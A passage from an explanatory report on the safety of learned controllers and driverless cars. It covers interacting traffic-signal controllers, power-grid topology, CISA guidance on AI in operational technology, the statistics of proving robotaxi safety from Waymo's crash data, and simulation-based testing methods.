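| A uses a longer green | 6 at A, 16 at B | 12 at A, 12 at B |

A longer green shortens A's queue by 4 cars whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both controllers therefore choose the longer green, and each junction ends up with 12 cars waiting instead of 10, even though neither controller has malfunctioned. If each controller's score counted both queues, neither would choose the longer green, because it adds 6 cars to the other queue and removes only 4 from its own.

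The junctions can also amplify a disturbance. Suppose each lengthens its green just enough to clear any surge of extra cars, and each extra car cleared at one junction adds 1.5 cars at the other. A surge of 4 cars at A becomes 6 at B, then 9 at A, then 13.5 at B, and keeps growing until the road is full or a maximum green time stops it. In general, if clearing one car at A adds *a* cars at B, and clearing one at B adds *b* at A, the surge grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1.

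If the junctions were further apart, clearing 4 cars at one might add only 2 at the other. The surge would then shrink to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the longer greens would leave only 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 cars waiting at each junction. So it can be reasonable for each junction to control its own signals, as long as little of its traffic spills over onto the next. When more does, Surtrac's forecasts help because B can prepare a green for the batch before it arrives.

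Learned controllers create a further problem, because each one's training data depend on how the others behave. Suppose the controller at junction A trains while neighbouring junction B runs a fixed timetable. A's data become out of date once B also starts to learn, and retraining A then changes the traffic at B. The two may settle down or keep changing, and testing either one against a fixed neighbour cannot show which will happen. Training them together on a shared score helps, but across a whole city it becomes hard to work out which junction's action improved the score.

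### Power grids

The equivalent research problem on a power grid is topology, meaning how the lines connect. A substation usually has two or more busbars, which are heavy conductors that join lines. Moving a line from one busbar to another changes the paths power takes, which can relieve an overloaded line without changing the output of any power station.

The number of arrangements grows very quickly. If six lines meet at a substation with two busbars, there are 2⁶/2 = 32 ways to divide them, since swapping the busbars gives the same division. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰, or about a million billion, arrangements. Many of these are useless or unsafe, but operators cannot examine more than a tiny fraction. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which learned controllers search for good arrangements on a simulated grid.

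In real control rooms, people generally decide on such changes, using software that calculates what would happen if any one line or generator failed. The equipment that acts without approval is mostly governors and relays that follow fixed rules. Having a learned controller propose arrangements for the conventional software to check and an operator to approve seems a more natural next step than giving it direct control.

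Grid operators have good reasons to be more cautious than the owner of a cooling plant. If a cooling controller fails, staff usually have a few minutes to go back to the old rules, whereas the Spanish blackout developed within seconds. A bad switching decision on the grid can also affect millions of people who do not share in the savings.

### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends limiting AI's active control of infrastructure when no human is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that large language models, which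 generate text and can invent facts, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies also want operators to consider first whether an existing, simpler technology would do the job. Operators that do use AI should test it away from the live plant, record its inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. The guidance does not specify those thresholds or settle whether tools that explain an AI system's decisions are good enough for this kind of equipment.

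Keeping a human in the loop is of little use for actions that must happen within a second. For those, good limits on the system and a good fallback matter more than whether somebody is watching.

CISA and its partners also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent way in. Google's 2018 controller would not fit this well because it sent commands from the cloud, although the local check limited what those commands could do. *Reflecting on Recurring Failures in IoT Development* (Anandayuvaraj and Davis, 2022) covers 22 failures of connected devices that two news outlets reported between 2015 and 2021. All six in critical infrastructure involved unauthorised access, and one cut power to 230,000 people. A small sample of news reports is poor evidence of how often learned controllers fail, but it shows that remote connections to infrastructure are a danger.

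The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act, and nothing seems to have directly replaced it. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and several partners released broader guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The US National Security Agency followed in October with advice on verifying every user and device in operational technology. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cited the December 2025 document as the joint guidance on using AI in such systems.

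CISA warns that staff who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. A manual fallback is of little use without somebody who can operate it. Regular practice would help, but running the plant without AI while nothing is wrong gives up some of the savings.

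## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

It would take about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars kill people no more often than American drivers did in 2013. Showing that they are slightly safer would take billions of miles. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can show a reduction in them much sooner, and Waymo has probably done so on city streets.

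### The arithmetic of a perfect record

Suppose a car has a chance r of causing a death in any one mile, and each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny. If rn is 3, this chance is about 5%. A fleet with a death rate of r or worse would therefore get through 3/r miles without a death at most one time in 20, so a clean record over that distance is good evidence that its rate is lower. For a general confidence level C, setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

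n = −ln(1 − C) / r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this rule to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, n is 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The distance is 64 million miles at 50% confidence and 422 million at 99%.

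A more recent death rate would not change the required distance much. It is 250 million miles at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and 300 million at 1.0. The choice of roads probably matters more, because the national rate mixes city streets with freeways and country roads, and cars with lorries and motorcycles.

The 95% means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time. It is easy to misread as the chance that a fleet that passes is safe.

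### Why small improvements take billions of miles

Any large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, and matching human drivers is a modest goal, so suppose the cars are 20% safer. If human drivers would cause D deaths over some distance, the cars would cause 0.8D on average, and the actual count would typically differ from that average by roughly its square root. To distinguish the improvement from chance at 95% confidence, 0.2D has to exceed 1.645 × √(0.8D), which makes D about 54. That requires 5 billion miles of driving, over which the cars would cause 43 deaths instead of 54.

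Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so this would take it 24 years at the current pace. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing, because it would have more than 43 deaths roughly half the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% in either direction takes even longer, because it requires enough driving to record 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

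Large improvements are much easier to show. One death in 435 million miles would show that a fleet beats the 2013 rate, and a fleet with a fifth of that rate would have about a three in four chance of having at most one death over that distance. The square-root method fails here because it gives 78 million miles, far less than even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive. Kalra and Paddock use that method only when they expect more than 30 failures, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all rely on an approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

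### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95%. Dividing 55 by the unrounded reduction of 0.948 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars must have had 3. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

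| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.6 would have 3 or more also only 2.5% of the time. These averages are about 15% and 1% of the 58 crashes estimated for human drivers, which gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This calculation treats the estimate of 58 as exact, but the advantage would be doubtful only if human drivers' true number were less than a sixth of that.

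More than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers come from the San Francisco area, where Waymo drove only 30% of its miles, so an error in the San Francisco benchmark would matter most. Without San Francisco, Waymo had 1 serious crash where human drivers would have had about 25, and the pessimistic end of the range is still a 78% reduction. The figures for individual cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 2 serious crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

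Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that count were fatal. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed. With one death, it would need 435 million miles, which it would reach in about April 2027 at its current pace.

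### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as they do, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as bad. Police-reported crashes in the US involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so making this mistake with national statistics exaggerates a robotaxi's relative crash rate by about 80%.

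The data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires. Waymo also requests the police report of any crash that may have caused a serious injury, so that police grade the injuries on both sides of the comparison.

The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it could hide a danger more typical of driverless cars, which is stopping somewhere awkward and causing other people to hit each other. The October 2025 crash on US 101, in which an SUV passing a stopped Waymo car collided with a pickup truck, seems to fall outside the comparison both because nothing touched the Waymo car and because it happened on a freeway.

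### Can anybody trust the company's numbers?

Waymo measures the miles, writes the crash reports and builds the benchmark. Critics have called for more independent evaluations, according to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Waymo replies that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reporting, and that anyone can download the company's data and match each crash to the federal record.

This openness has some value because outsiders can check Waymo's sums and classifications. Waymo (2025) acknowledges in its release notes, for example, that an earlier download wrongly marked eight crashes as having no reported injury, though the published rates were correct. Outsiders still rely on Waymo for the mileage, however. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, has said that the consistent results across cities support the conclusions. Her endorsement appears in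 a post by Waymo (2026), so it is not quite the independent evaluation that critics want.

It is hard to believe that Waymo has concealed its worst crashes. If its cars were really no better than human drivers, it would have had to hide about 55 crashes with serious injuries, which tend to involve police, hospitals and lawyers. Minor crashes are easier to miss, because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with no injuries and $1,000 or less in damage. Waymo has also stopped comparing its rate of such crashes with that of human drivers.

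Human drivers under-report too. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. The correction uses a national estimate, which may not fit every city. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any under-reporting of those by human drivers makes Waymo's cars look worse by comparison than they are.

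### Are the roads and drivers comparable?

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and they drive only on roads it has already mapped. Weighting the benchmark by location partly accounts for this, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day. That may make Waymo look less safe by comparison if its riders travel late at night, when human crash rates are higher. But Waymo can also pause its service in a storm while human drivers carry on, which may make it look safer.

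Bad weather is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of human driving takes place in storms that triple the crash rate. Excluding that driving would lower the average rate by only 9%, from 1.10 times the dry-weather rate to 1.00. The expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to 53.

The average driver is also a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same were true of serious-injury crashes, removing them but keeping the drunk drivers' miles would leave 34 expected crashes. Waymo's 3 would still be about 90% fewer. This comparison is hard on Waymo, since its cars also get hit by drunk drivers.

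A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury count. Waymo replies, persuasively, that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

Freeways are a bigger gap. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its results apply only to other roads. Freeway speeds are higher and a stopped car is more dangerous there, so the 95% may not apply to them.

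### Whose safety record is it, if the software keeps changing?

Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles using many versions of the software and several generations of hardware. Waymo defends combining these miles, arguing that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles make up much of the total because the fleet has grown so quickly.

Both points are true, but using only recent software makes the estimate much less certain. At the end of March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94% reduction, which implies 50 expected and 3 observed. The next three months therefore added about 8 expected crashes and apparently no actual ones, though late police reports could change this. Based on those three months alone, the 95% range for the number of serious crashes is 0 to 3.7, so the reduction could be as small as 54%, which is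 still encouraging but much less impressive than 85%.

### Peer-reviewed studies and insurance claims

Waymo's methods have passed peer review, but its latest totals have not. The largest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current distance. Peer review does not make this work independent, because its lead authors also wrote the paper on the human benchmark.

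Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on whether anybody called the police. In a peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles, which Waymo lists as still under review, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers in newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage probably does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

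The later insurance study counts claims that other people make, which depend partly on who was at fault, while the crash comparison includes every crash in which somebody hits a Waymo car. The studies' agreement is reassuring, although Swiss Re worked with Waymo, and each insurance study covers less than a tenth of the current miles.

Other companies' data support much weaker conclusions. Tesla's cars drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas up to 18 October 2026. If nobody had been hurt, the zero-failure rule would show only that Tesla's rate was below about 4.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers across its own cities is 3.77, so even a record with no injuries would not show that Tesla's cars did better than human drivers. Baidu's 240 million driverless kilometres, or about 150 million miles, would be enough for a good comparison of injuries,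 but the comparison would also need a crash count as complete as Waymo's and a benchmark for Chinese cities.

### Counting what engineers already know

Engineers may also have evidence about a car's safety from separate checks of its emergency braking or from long tests in simulation. Bayesian methods use this evidence to set an initial degree of belief that the car is safe, then update that belief as road miles accumulate.

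The difficulty is that nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible death rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The method then assumes the worst about the other 10%, which is that the car is only just more dangerous than human drivers. (A much more dangerous car would soon give itself away.)

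The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour. Every mile without a death improves the odds slightly, and after n such miles they are 9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n) to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the car reaches those odds after 69 million miles instead of 275 million. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles.

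The result here depends mostly on the starting belief, which is very strong. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers hardly needs the road test. The method's main virtue may be that the assessor has to state this belief openly, so a regulator can ask what justifies the 90%.

A single death would also greatly increase the miles the optimistic assessor needs, to about 1.6 billion by the same formula. In the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs, a car that met its target would almost never kill anybody, so a death suggests that this car did not meet it.

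### New software, similar miles and vague logs

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very ambitious target, but has only weaker grounds for believing that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculations apply when a car moves to a new city.

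All these calculations assume that every mile is equally informative. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Philip Koopman calls RAND's paper dated and says later work has explored many limits to this kind of calculation. One such limit is that miles are correlated. A thousand cars running the same software on the same sunny streets provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests would, and one bad update could cause several crashes in a week. The Poisson ranges for Waymo are therefore probably a little too narrow.

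*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor has any doubt that the miles are independent, a long run without failures can eventually lower confidence in the car. At first the clean record suggests a safe car, but as it grows, it fits equally well with the idea that failures come in clusters and the car has stayed in easy conditions. A few isolated failures can then raise confidence, because they show that the testing was able to reveal a problem. The result is a reason to vary the roads and weather instead of adding more miles of the same kind. It does not justify distrusting every good record, because it assumes the most sceptical belief an assessor could reasonably hold.

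Poor records can also mislead. The preprint *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a component that decides whether to override a car's planned action. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a moderate number of further successful decisions can restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. An equally cautious assessor who knows the type of failure can need about a thousand times as many, and under weaker starting beliefs no number is enough.

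The type of mistake matters because a good component might almost never make one kind, so a single mistake of that kind is strong evidence that a component is not good. If the log is too vague to show the type, even an assessor who tries to be cautious ends up too optimistic. When there are no failures, the type makes no difference. The results hold only between major software updates, and they concern single decisions, so they do not translate directly into miles.

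### What a good average can hide

Waymo's improvement varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes, though Jang's results suggest that the other driver usually hits the Waymo car.

Averages hide much more about rare situations. Suppose a car meets a certain hazard once every 10 million miles and seriously injures somebody in one encounter out of ten. Over 271 million miles, there would be about 27 encounters and 3 serious crashes. A single flaw like this could account for all of Waymo's serious crashes, and its cars would still be 95% better than human drivers on average. Yet a person in front of the car during such an encounter would face a one in ten risk of serious injury.

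Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in the injury figures. The empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, within the period these figures cover, but injured nobody. A car that sets off past a stopped school bus will appear in the figures only if it hits a child or another vehicle.

The zero-failure rule also applies to single behaviours, with encounters in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car handles a situation correctly at least 99% of the time, a company needs about 300 encounters without a mistake. If the situation comes up once in a million miles, 300 encounters would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving, more than all the miles in Waymo's crash statistics to June 2026. Developers therefore simulate most such encounters.

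## Can simulation replace road miles?

Simulation can replace road miles for much fault-finding. A company can simulate 300 encounters with a rare hazard in an afternoon, instead of driving 300 million miles to meet them. But simulation alone cannot yet show how rarely a car will kill somebody, because its estimate depends on how well the simulator reproduces sensors and human behaviour. Developers can check that only against the real world.

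### From a written situation to a test

A scenario describes a traffic situation with adjustable values, such as speeds and distances. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and their ranges. A concrete scenario gives every variable a value, so a computer can run it.

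Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, reduce the cut-in to the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. They sort the combinations by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision. Ignoring any delay before braking, if the other car is 10 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the tested car must brake at 5²/(2 × 10) = 1.25 metres per second squared, which is gentle. With a gap of 1 metre, it would need to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared, which is beyond an ordinary car. Tests at either extreme reveal little, so the method skips them and uses most of its tests on hard but survivable cases.

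The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded driving to find out which values occur in practice. They ended up with 36 concrete tests and ran each three times, because driving software does not always respond the same way.

### Ten billion tests

Testing every combination of two variables is manageable, but ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. At one second per test, a single computer would need 317 years. Ten thousand computers would finish in 12 days, but with two more variables they would need three years. The next software update might require all the tests to be run again.

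Ten variables can describe only a simple scene. The position, speed and direction of one pedestrian and one other car, plus the tested car's own speed, already take up seven, before weather or darkness is included. Ten values for each variable may also be too few, because a car might brake in time at gaps of 10 and 15 metres but not at 12.

### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, so picking them at random wastes most of the computing time. Importance sampling picks dangerous cases more often than they occur, then corrects the results for this oversampling.

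The tester starts with a model of ordinary traffic, which gives each case x a probability p(x). The tester then chooses a different set of probabilities, q(x), that favours danger, and the computer draws its cases from q. Each crash counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash. If a cut-in makes up one in 100,000 ordinary runs but one in 10 test runs, for example, a crash in it has a weight of 1/10,000. For n runs, the estimate is

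crash probability ≈ (sum of the weights of all crashes) / n

Suppose the true probability of a crash is one in a million per run. Chance variation in a count of crashes is about the square root of the count, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs of plain simulation. If sampling from q raises the probability of a crash to one in 100, and every crash has a weight of about 1/10,000, then 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × (1/10,000)/10,000, or one in a million, also with a relative error of about 10%.

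### When the weights vary widely

The saving depends on the crashes having similar weights. Suppose instead that half of all crashes come from cut-ins, which the tester draws very often, and half come from a fault at roundabouts, which the tester thought harmless and left at their natural frequency. A roundabout crash then happens once in two million runs and has a weight of 1. There is a 99.5% chance that 10,000 runs will include no roundabout crashes, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate, with no sign in the results that anything is missing. Otherwise, a single roundabout crash will add 1/10,000 to the estimate and make it about 100 times too high. The method is still unbiased, because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but almost every individual result is badly wrong.

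Long drives make weights vary too, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q at every time step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. If it is 0.9, the weight is about 1/38,000. Liu and colleagues limit this variation by changing the behaviour of only one car at a time, the most threatening one, and only at critical moments, so all the other ratios are exactly 1.

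The sampler identifies the most threatening car by predicting how the tested car will respond, using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the tested car. This works badly for mistakes that people don't make. If the software freezes at an empty roundabout, for example, the model wouldn't predict it, so the sampler would have no basis for concentrating tests there.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a fixed share of cases from the ordinary distribution, which caps the weights. If the share is a fifth, no weight can exceed 5. The cap rules out weights in the thousands, but it would not have helped in the roundabout example, where a weight of 1 was already far too large. The method also retrains the prediction of failures as test results arrive. The prediction's average precision, a measure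 of how well it picks out failures, rose from 0.12 to 0.59 in one trial but only from 0.08 to 0.16 and from 0.18 to 0.27 in two others. The trials used two simple games and a simulated walking robot, so the benefit for cars is uncertain.

### Simulated drivers trained to cause trouble

The best-known use of importance sampling for driverless cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in Nature. It built on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues), which made occasional adversarial changes to otherwise natural traffic. The 2023 study used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding simulated drivers to challenge the tested car. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and useless for this training, so the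 researchers deleted those moments and trained only on the critical ones (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would cut 275 million simulated miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. They also tried the method with a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic.

The speed-up is relative to plain simulation of the same traffic, and "unbiased" means only that both methods would give the same answer on average. If the simulated drivers cause twice as many crashes as real ones, both methods will be wrong. The simulated traffic at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, is based on data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the study. Drivers in other cities, such as Phoenix or Wuhan,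 may behave differently.

### A driving test for software

The same research group has since combined fixed scenarios with free-flowing simulated traffic. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar combination already in use at Waymo, but the Michigan version is meant for outside testers who cannot inspect the software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an early account of the Michigan method, called the fixed scenarios a "Driver Licensing Test".

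Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. Its driving was uneven, and it passed 6 of 14 fixed scenarios, where a single collision meant failure.

| Situation | Concrete tests | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
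| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

The two pedestrian results resemble the Uber crash in Tempe, where the designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A tester who tried only crosswalks would have seen the software pass every pedestrian test. The software could also pass a test while driving badly. About four times out of five, it overreacted to the car cutting in, which could cause a rear-end crash.

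In free-flowing traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with an estimated once every 330,000 miles for human drivers. It also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers fixed. Autoware is research software and probably much worse than the software in a commercial robotaxi, so its crash rate is weak evidence about the cars on the road. The result does show that the method can detect bad driving software without putting anybody at risk. Detecting software that is slightly worse than a human driver would be much harder, because errors in the simulator could be larger than the difference.

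### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A simulated driver trained to cause crashes can always succeed by swerving into the tested car at the last moment, but testers learn nothing about that car's software from such a crash.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. They take this standard from a United Nations regulation and use a mathematical model of how such a driver brakes. On recorded city traffic, the model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes their method generated, about twice the share for the best rival method. Two alternative models of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and 2.2% were unavoidable for all three.

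The share was lower on Chinese highways (76.4%) and at German roundabouts (57.5%). The reference driver mainly brakes, which helps less when a car approaches from the side, so steering might have prevented some of the "unavoidable" roundabout crashes. The experiments tested research planning software instead of a complete commercial system.

The standard also seems to test the response to a danger more than the driving that led to it, so a car that was already going too fast could still pass. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver, made after its car hit a child in Santa Monica, has the same weakness. Free-flowing simulated traffic can reveal this kind of mistake, because a car that often drives too fast will have more crashes in total.

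### Testing pieces of a route once

Routes share many parts, so testing each part once might save work. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated car on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a bend, then combined the results to predict how it would behave on seven longer routes. A car coming out of a bend may enter an intersection more slowly than it did when the intersection was tested separately, so the method uses importance sampling to adjust for the difference.

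Researchers checked four properties on each route, such as whether the car nearly stopped more than once, and compared the method's predictions with full simulations. Most of the 28 predictions were within a few percentage points, and the worst was off by 11.6. With 15 minutes for each part, the method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as full simulation did in 15 minutes, and its average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for full simulation. When the four parts had to share 15 minutes, the method's average error was 3.8, almost the same as full simulation's. The saving therefore comes from reusing the same parts on many routes.

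An estimate with an error of three percentage points is acceptable for something that happens on 60% of trips, but useless for a crash that happens on one in a million. The method also assumes that the car's actions depend only on the current situation. A car that has to keep following a police officer's signal after a lorry hides the officer would break that assumption.

### What the simulated car sees

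Many simulations skip the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of objects. This is fast and good for testing decisions, but it leaves out perception errors. The Waymo cars that hit chains and gates might have stopped every time in a simulator that put those objects on the list.

Sensors are hard to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce effects such as laser pulses scattering in rain or low sun washing out a camera image. A neural network may also respond to flaws in the artificial image that a person would not notice, which can make the software look better or worse than it is.

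Developers can instead replay recordings from real sensors. These are realistic until the new software drives differently from the original car. If it brakes where the original car drove on, the recorded images still show the view from the original car's position, and the other drivers in the recording do not respond to the braking. Developers can reconstruct the scene from the new position, but then they are relying on simulated sensors again.

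Driving a real car among virtual traffic on a test track exercises its tyres, brakes and steering, but if the car receives the positions of the virtual vehicles electronically, it does not have to detect them.

### Simulated people who react wrongly

A small error in a simulated driver's reaction time can make a crash look like a safe stop. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard from 13 metres per second, and a driver 15 metres behind at the same speed brakes equally hard after a delay. A simulated driver with a delay of 1 second covers 13 metres before braking and stops 2 metres behind the robotaxi. A real driver who takes 1.5 seconds covers 19.5 metres before braking and hits it. If simulated drivers react faster than real ones, a planner that brakes abruptly will look safer than it is.

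Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. This reproduces distraction better than adding a fixed delay to every driver's reactions, which would produce too many crashes elsewhere. It does not cover deliberate behaviour, such as a pedestrian who steps out because they expect a robotaxi to stop. People may also change their behaviour as they get used to driverless cars, which would make older data misleading.

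### Checking the simulator against the track and the road

On a test track, developers can run the same concrete scenario with a real car and compare its speed, position and braking with the simulation. Small differences matter most when the simulated car barely passes. A car travelling at 13 metres per second stops in 14.1 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and in 15.4 metres if it brakes at 5.5. If the simulator assumes the higher figure but the real car only achieves the lower one, a car that stops 1 metre short of an obstacle in simulation would hit it on the track.

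Track tests cannot show whether simulated traffic is realistic, so developers compare it with road data. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often the simulated human drivers in their simulator make each kind of error until the crashes matched real ones. These drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because of the adjustment, the close match does not show that the simulator can predict anything new. The researchers had no real data with which to compare traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

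A harder test would be to tune the simulator on one city's crashes and then predict another's. A company could also predict how often a new version of its software will brake hard, then put it on the road and count. Hard braking is common enough to check within weeks, but deaths are too rare. Confirming a simulated death rate to within 20% would take the same billions of road miles as measuring it directly, so simulation does not remove the need for those miles. Accurate predictions of common events can make the simulator's predictions of deaths more believable, but only if the same behaviour causes both.

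### Scenarios nobody imagined

ISO 21448, the industry standard for design insufficiencies, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. The unknown, unsafe scenarios are the difficult ones because engineers cannot write tests for situations they have not thought of.

Free-flowing traffic produces combinations that no engineer wrote down. Software can also invent the scenarios. In Hodge and colleagues' framework, one language model proposes scenarios for an autonomous system, a second criticises them, and the results of each simulation guide the next proposals. The framework runs on a laptop, so small companies could use it too.

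These methods can only combine what the simulator includes. The Michigan tests of Autoware simulated daytime driving under sunny or cloudy skies, so however long they ran, they would not have produced a flood like the one that swept a Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio. Once such an event has happened on the road, engineers can add it to the simulator and run thousands of variations.

However, strange events should not get all the attention. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

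### When to stop testing

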